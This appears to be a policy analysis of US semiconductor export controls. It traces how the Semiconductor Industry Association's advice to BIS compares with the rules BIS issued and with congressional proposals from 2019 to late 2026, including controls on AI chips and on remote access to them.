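In its filing, SIA labels the study of manufacturing incentives "SIA-sponsored" but does not identify who paid for the separate study behind the $83 billion figure. This matters because both estimates depend heavily on how the consultants set them up. They treated a US chip as replaceable if foreign competitors had at least 10% of the market. That is a reasonable sign that an alternative exists, but a supplier with a tenth of the market may not be able to match the American product's performance or supply the rest of the market at once. The $83 billion is the loss in an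 extreme case, complete decoupling from China, so it cannot be used to estimate the cost of a narrow control on the specific technologies BIS was asking about.

SIA also had more evidence than in 2019 that customers were "designing out" American chips. It reported that this had intensified after BIS tightened its rules on military users and extended US controls to certain foreign-made products destined for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Citing the Wall Street Journal, it added that Huawei had removed US chips from its 5G base stations. This time SIA had named a customer and a product, but Huawei was the target of the restrictions and had to find other suppliers. Its case does not show SIA's wider claim that unrestricted customers were abandoning American chips as a precaution.

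### The dispute over delay

By June 2021, BIS had published nothing further about the foundational-technology notice, which received 54 comments, compared with 246 on the 2018 emerging-technology notice. Those counts come from Rafaelof (2021), *Unfinished Business*, a staff report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Rafaelof concluded that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities", though the commission noted that a staff report does not necessarily represent its views.

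Rafaelof's main concern was foreign investment. Under Treasury rules, CFIUS relied on Commerce's control lists to determine which deals investors had to report. Because Commerce had identified no foundational technologies and few emerging ones, some sensitive deals could go unreported. Rafaelof cited CSET research that found just over $17 billion of foreign investment in US AI start-ups in 2019 and 2020, and argued that clear definitions would likely have triggered mandatory filings for some of it, though the amount is unknown. CFIUS could also act without a list, as it did in May 2020 when it stopped a California maker of robotic exoskeletons from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors.

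The report also suggests why the work was slow. BIS had assigned an advisory committee to the subject in 2018, but the committee did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020 and had met only twice more by the following June. BIS had asked Congress for five more positions to help identify technologies. SIA had warned in its filing that the task would need significant numbers of new engineers and scientists (comment 5).

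Section 1758 calls for an ongoing process and for controls on the technologies it identifies, so BIS could comply one technology at a time rather than finish a "list", as Rafaelof wrote it had to. Commerce made roughly that argument when it answered that it had issued four rules on emerging technologies. In September 2021 Jeremy Pelter, the acting under secretary in charge of BIS, defended the bureau's work through the multilateral regimes.

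That defence works better for emerging technologies than for foundational ones. BIS's first emerging-technology controls, in June 2020, covered 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons, and Rafaelof found that they grew out of multilateral consultations. SIA had recommended this route, which takes time. But while BIS had issued four rules on emerging technologies, it had not yet proposed any controls on foundational ones.

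### Why BIS dropped the two labels

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its change of approach in a proposed rule of 23 May 2022 on four marine toxins (87 FR 31195). In *Commerce Control List* (2022), it said that it would no longer label technologies "emerging" or "foundational" when it used section 1758, and would instead call everything it identified a "Section 1758 technology". The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* presented the change as an attempt to speed up controls after criticism of BIS's pace.

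BIS gave several reasons for not classifying technologies as either emerging or foundational. Congress had not defined the terms or required different treatment for the two groups, and sorting technologies into them had "sometimes delayed the imposition of controls". Some technologies fit both groups. One manufacturer may treat a technique as a small improvement on what it already produces, while its competitors are still developing it. The toxins, another example, occur in nature and are not new, but recent methods had made them easier to isolate and purify, and therefore to turn into weapons.

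BIS had also considered the comments on the 2020 notice. Several asked for specific parameters to define foundational technologies, but BIS did not think those parameters provided "a meaningful distinction" from emerging ones. SIA's filings support this view, since its definitions of the two categories share most of their conditions and SIA had itself called the statutory standards identical. The label also did not affect the strength of a control or CFIUS's powers.

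In the toxin proposal, BIS was also using section 1758 to control physical goods, which shows how it was treating SIA's argument about "technology". BIS said it had identified the "synthesis and collection" of the toxins, which sounds like know-how, but it proposed to put the toxins themselves on the Commerce Control List. Controls on the technology for making them would follow from that entry. The controls would also be unilateral unless the Australia Group, the regime for chemical and biological weapons, adopted similar ones.

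Representative McCaul, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused BIS of dodging its statutory responsibility under the 2018 legislative compromise. BIS was right that the label had no legal effect, but McCaul was right to worry about oversight. Under a single label, BIS could issue many controls on new technologies and none on the mature technologies Congress also had in mind, and no one could tell from the total number of controls.

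In December 2023 McCaul, by then the committee's chairman, published a review of BIS that found zero foundational-technology controls. The figure is damaging for the period up to May 2022, but it means less after that because BIS had stopped applying the label. An outsider would have to examine each new control to decide whether the technology was mature.

BIS's decision to drop the labels "emerging" and "foundational" ended the attempt to define the two terms, the first thing each notice had asked the public to help with. In the May 2022 proposal, BIS did not announce the withdrawal of either the 2018 or the 2020 notice. It wrote that the factors described in both would continue to inform its choices, along with ECRA's policy statement and the three statutory factors.

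### Proposals in Congress in 2026

As of April 2026, Congress had kept both "emerging" and "foundational" technologies in Section 1758, which is printed in the U.S. Code as *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. McCaul's latest proposals would keep that text but change the system around it.

His bill, H.R. 8284, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026). As introduced on 15 April, it would require eight technical advisory committees, including one for emerging and foundational technologies. Each committee would meet at least every 120 days and send Congress an annual assessment, and Commerce would have to give Congress the minutes of every meeting. Members would come in equal parts from industry, academia and national security. These rules would make inactivity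 easier to see, but the bill sets no deadline for BIS to identify a foundational technology and does not require it to bring back the separate labels.

The bill would also restrict "is informed" letters, which SIA had recommended as a precise alternative to industry-wide controls. A letter would lapse 60 days after BIS issued a licence under it, unless the government published the letter or wrote its terms into a regulation. A letter that led only to refusals could therefore apparently stay in force unpublished.

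The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–1 on 22 April to send an amended version of H.R. 8284 to the full House, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The same day, it approved H.R. 6058, on multilateral coordination of the chip supply chain, by 44–0. The vote on H.R. 8036 was closer, at 25–19. That bill would let the Departments of State, Defense and Energy submit proposed export rules to an interagency review board, which could let them bypass a slow Commerce Department.

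In June McCaul offered most of his bill again as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) also leaves section 1758 unchanged, but it drops the requirement for equal shares on the advisory committees, so industry could hold more of the seats. Representative Brian Mast filed a more direct proposal, also titled *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would insert a new section 1758A requiring licences for exports of certain chips to countries of concern. Congress would then choose which products to control, without the search for technologies that it assigned to the agencies in 2018.

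The House Rules Committee decided which of these amendments members could offer on the floor, so filing them did not make them part of the defence bill. The House passed its version 216–212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing that version with a separate one from the Senate Armed Services Committee.

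## Did the chip controls that came later follow SIA's advice?

BIS came closest to SIA's advice in August 2022, when it adopted controls on four technologies that other governments had already agreed to restrict. Two months later it imposed much broader controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, without waiting for other countries or for public comment. Most chip controls since then have resembled the October measures.

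### The closest match

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) took effect on 15 August 2022, apart from one delayed entry. The Wassenaar members had agreed on all four items the previous December. One was combustion technology for gas turbine engines. The other three concern chips:

- **Gallium oxide and diamond substrates.** A substrate is the base material on which a manufacturer builds a chip. BIS expected devices built on these two to work at higher voltages and temperatures than those made from gallium nitride or silicon carbide, the leading materials for high-power electronics.
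- **Design software for gate-all-around transistors.** A transistor's gate switches the current on and off. In this design the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current, which reduces leakage and helps manufacturers reach the 3-nanometre generation and below. The software turns a description of a circuit's logic into the layout a factory needs.

BIS waited for a multilateral regime to agree to these controls, as SIA had asked. It also described the military uses of each technology, as SIA wanted, but did not discuss the effect on US research or the cost to the economy. By controlling substrates, which are physical goods, and a design tool, which is software, BIS in practice rejected SIA's reading of "technology". Strictly applied, SIA's 2019 definition would have excluded all four items, because it left out anything a multilateral control already covered. BIS treated the section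 1758 label as a reason to publish these controls before the other decisions from the same Wassenaar meeting.

BIS partly followed SIA's advice on public comment. BIS's technical advisory committees had recommended a comment period for the design software, because the same tools are used for many kinds of chip and companies could not easily tell which tools the control covered. BIS took comments until 14 September and started the control a month later. It did not invite comments on the substrates.

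### Two letters and a series of rules

Later in August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, and it sent AMD a similar notice. These were "is informed" letters, which SIA had recommended in 2019 as a narrower alternative to industry-wide controls. The letters were narrow only in that they bound two sellers. They targeted a level of chip performance, so they affected every Chinese customer for those products, including purely commercial ones. They took effect immediately, without public comment. BIS wrote similar restrictions into a regulation that October.

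| Measure | What it covered | Legal basis | Who acted | Public comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 rule | Chip substrates, design software, engine technology | Section 1758 | Wassenaar members | On the design software only, before that control began |
| August 2022 letters | Nvidia and AMD AI chips | Power to notify a company | United States | None |
| October 2022 rule | AI chips, chipmaking equipment, related end uses | General powers (inferred) | United States | After it took effect |
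| October 2023 rules | Revised limits on the same items | General powers (inferred) | United States, with separate Japanese and Dutch equipment controls | Still open when they took effect |
| September 2024 rule | Chipmaking equipment, gate-all-around technology, quantum items, 3D printing | Cites section 1758 | United States and partners | After it took effect |
| December 2024 rule | High-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment | General powers (inferred) | United States | After it took effect |
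| January 2025 AI Diffusion rule | AI chips worldwide, some AI model weights | General powers (inferred) | United States | Closed the day most duties were to begin |
| January 2026 rule | Licensing of H200-class chips for China | Sections 1753 and 1754 | United States | None beforehand |
| November 2026 rule | AI chips, including remote access to them | ECRA | United States | After it took effect |

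The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced chips, computers containing them, certain manufacturing equipment, and other items meant for supercomputers or chip factories. The rule took effect on 7 October, six days before it appeared in the Federal Register. Comments were due on 12 December, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022). The October 2023 update was also titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Both rules were interim final rules, which let an agency act before taking comments.

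The AI chip controls probably rest on sections 1753 and 1754 of ECRA, which give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) general powers to regulate exports and maintain a control list. The clearest evidence is BIS's January 2026 amendment to those controls, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which changed the licensing policy for AI chips and cited both sections as its authority.

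If so, SIA gained very little from arguing that section 1758 doesn't cover finished chips. BIS controlled them under its other powers, which didn't carry the requirements SIA had relied on in its argument.

### Allied controls and the September 2024 rule

In 2020, SIA warned that if the United States imposed controls first, allies would hold back and take American sales. After the American rule of October 2022, Japan introduced its own controls on advanced chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September. Acting first therefore did not prevent cooperation, although Japanese and Dutch companies had time to sell before their own countries' controls began.

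In comments of 17 January 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) wrote that the results of talks with allies "fall well short of the rhetoric". It argued that even governments with similar lists of controlled products had not adopted anything like the US controls on end uses and end users. A Japanese toolmaker could therefore supply some Chinese factories that an American toolmaker could not.

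In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closer to SIA's 2020 plan for a smaller group of producing countries. Its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) imposed controls on semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items to match those of several partners. According to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024), the new licence requirements applied worldwide, but countries with comparable controls could qualify for an exception. The exception gave allies a reason to adopt such controls, which SIA's plan had not given them.

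The items were not yet on a multilateral list. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block additions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited section 1758(c)(1), which covers proposing technologies to the multilateral regimes, and committed to seeking the items' addition. Under SIA's plan, BIS would have tried Wassenaar first. BIS also put the rule into effect before hearing from the public.

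Industry groups do not agree that this counted as joint action. SEMI (2026), the trade association for chipmaking-equipment suppliers, lists the controls from October 2022 to September 2024 under the heading "Expansion of Unilateral U.S. Controls". The heading fits the 2022 rule better than the 2024 one, which was unilateral only in the sense that each government acted under its own law, without agreement through a multilateral export-control regime.

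### How the foreign direct product rule changed the argument

SIA's case against unilateral controls assumed that they bind American companies and leave foreign competitors free to take the sale. The foreign direct product rule weakens that assumption by applying US controls to items made abroad if the manufacturer used specified American technology or software, or made them in a plant that depends on equipment derived from them. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need a US licence even if no American company sells it. BIS added new versions of the rule in October 2022 (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls*, 2022).

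The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data quickly to an AI processor. SIA's 2019 definition would have ruled out this control because Korean companies supplied the memory. But the foreign direct product rule also covers memory made abroad with American tools, so a Chinese buyer could not simply turn to a Korean supplier.

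SIA responds that such rules eventually drive American content out of foreign products. In its January 2024 comments, it wrote that customers, including some the rules did not directly affect, were avoiding US components and equipment for fear of "tainting" their own goods. The risk is plausible because the foreign direct product rule makes using American tools a legal liability for the buyer. How soon it matters depends on how easily a factory can replace those tools.

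SIA's evidence was narrower than the claim. SIA cited a market analysis in which Chinese toolmakers won 47.25% of equipment tenders by Chinese chip factories from January to August 2023. It gave no earlier figure for comparison, and Chinese factories had a direct reason to replace American tools. The figure does not show that customers in third countries were also replacing American tools.

SIA's argument about older technology is stronger. If the United States controls only the most advanced products, a Chinese supplier has a small market in which to recover the high cost of catching up. If it also controls less advanced products, Chinese suppliers gain a large protected market, and the revenue can pay for developing better ones. SIA added that limits on servicing American machines already in China were pushing even makers of older chips to buy Chinese replacements. BIS did make some allowance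 for foreign competition in its end-use rules for chip factories and supercomputers, under which it reviews applications case by case where an equivalent foreign product needs no US licence.

### The AI Diffusion rule and its replacement

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion rule, which would have extended licensing for AI chips to most of the world. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen low-risk destinations had the easiest access, arms-embargoed countries such as China had almost none, and every other country had a cap equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. The rule set this cap at 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations.

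In the *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), SIA's chief executive said the association was "deeply disappointed". In its formal comments of 15 April, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) complained that BIS had written the rule without formally consulting industry. SIA filed these comments a month before the 15 May deadline because most of the new requirements were to begin that day.

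Some of its objections were practical. India and Luxembourg had the same cap, and a single large cloud company could use up a country's entire allowance. BIS might also count the same silicon several times as unfinished chips moved between factories in different countries. A company could have pointed out these defects before publication, which supports SIA's long-standing request for proposed rules.

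In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule, but BIS did not remove the rule from its regulations for another 18 months. The delay left companies unsure whether an older requirement still applied. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, and the AI Diffusion rule had moved that requirement to another part of the EAR (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026).

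BIS had meanwhile relaxed its policy on sales to China itself. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 there in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, as Pillsbury (2026) reported. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, and it cannot ship more than half as much of a product to China as to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips first.

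In 2019, SIA asked the government not to use export controls, or appear to use them, for trade or industrial policy. A fee on sales and a preference for domestic buyers are hard to separate from those aims. BIS defended the supply conditions as a security measure to keep China's computing capacity from exceeding that of the United States.

The current rule dates from 19 November 2026. BIS described it as written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

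- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H200s.
- Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered customers.
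- BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion rule, including its control on AI model weights, but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

Before this rule, BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export, a position it took in 2009 and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce used ECRA to act without prior notice and comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

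In some respects the November rule is closer to SIA's advice than the AI Diffusion rule was. BIS dropped the quotas and largely returned to its existing country groups, as SIA had requested in April 2025. The remote-access control also depends on what the chips are for and who benefits, which is the kind of targeting SIA preferred in 2019. But the control applies worldwide, no matter how small the American share of a foreign-made product that contains the chips. BIS also again heard from companies only after the rule was in force.

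### What has happened to Chinese output and American sales

By 2026 China was still making far fewer AI chips than the United States. In Senate testimony that June, Feith (2026) cited estimates from the think tank IFP that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips that year, and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000. The US figure is at least 43 times Huawei's, though the comparison leaves out other Chinese manufacturers. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that limited access to advanced chips holds them back.

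These figures are evidence against the idea that unilateral controls quickly produce an equal competitor, but they do not show how much China would have produced without the controls. Charles Wessner of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told lawmakers that Chinese firms had made "substantial progress in overcoming the effects of controls", including in chipmaking equipment, according to S&P Global. His testimony is consistent with the figures, since a country can make rapid progress from a very low base without catching up.

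Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) offers a way to see what is at stake. The research firm compared the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including rented and smuggled capacity:

| Policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030, weak Chinese production | US lead in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, transactional approach | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
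| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

At any level of Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. But SIA argues that controls themselves encourage Chinese production. If strict enforcement made Chinese production strong instead of weak, the U.S. lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under the looser policy with weak production, though the lead in 2027 would still have been larger under strict enforcement. Rhodium's scenarios do not establish how strongly controls affect Chinese output, and the long-term case for or against controls depends heavily on that effect.

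The commercial losses are easier to see. China accounted for 35% of US chip sales in 2022, according to SIA. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold stock and purchase commitments. SIA was right that such controls can be expensive, but one company's loss does not show that the industry's research spending fell.

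Lifting a restriction also doesn't necessarily bring the customers back. In December 2025, days after President Trump announced the H200 policy, the White House adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. American controls may have strengthened that policy, but it is now a separate obstacle to American sales.

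### What SIA kept and what it changed

SIA's main position has changed little since 2019. It still accepts export controls in principle, opposes unilateral ones, and warns that customers will design out American products. In January 2024 it again cited the satellite industry as a precedent. It has also kept asking BIS to consult companies before issuing rules.

SIA's test for foreign competition has become more reasonable. In 2019, it would have ruled out a control if anyone abroad was developing the technology. In April 2025, it asked for "a verifiable assessment" of whether foreign items were comparable in quality and available in large enough quantities to make US controls ineffective. Under that test, a small or inferior foreign supplier would not be enough to block a control. This is a better standard for AI chips, because a rival may have a working product but little capacity to make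 it.

SIA has become more critical of controls on particular buyers. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions on listed companies to affiliates at least half owned by those companies. In its comments that October, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) objected that the change could restrict tens of thousands more businesses, many of them buying ordinary products that foreign companies also sell. It also repeated its 2024 point that allied governments have no equivalent of the US Entity List.

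SIA had not abandoned its 2019 advice, since it still wanted BIS to restrict specific companies where BIS had evidence of diversion. But the objection about allies applies to every entry on the Entity List, including the narrow ones SIA had recommended. BIS suspended the affiliates rule that November as part of a trade truce with China, with the suspension set to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

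Company-by-company controls spare other buyers, but another weakness is that they depend on officials being willing to list a company, as a case from late 2026 shows. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium recounts reports that Commerce stalled Megaspeed's listing for months after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November, after the reports became public.

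SIA has also opposed an export-control bill in Congress. Its *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act* (2025) said the bill would extend restrictions to more than 140 additional countries, cover some gaming chips and write outdated performance limits into law. The letter also objected to government control over which customers receive chips first. A few months later, BIS made a similar preference for American buyers a condition of H200 sales to China.

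In March 2026 SIA opposed the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on chips to detect diversion. The *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) condemned illicit diversion but called the mechanisms "untested, and potentially infeasible". In 2019 SIA had argued mostly about which technologies BIS should control, but by 2026 it was also arguing about how companies should track chips after selling them.
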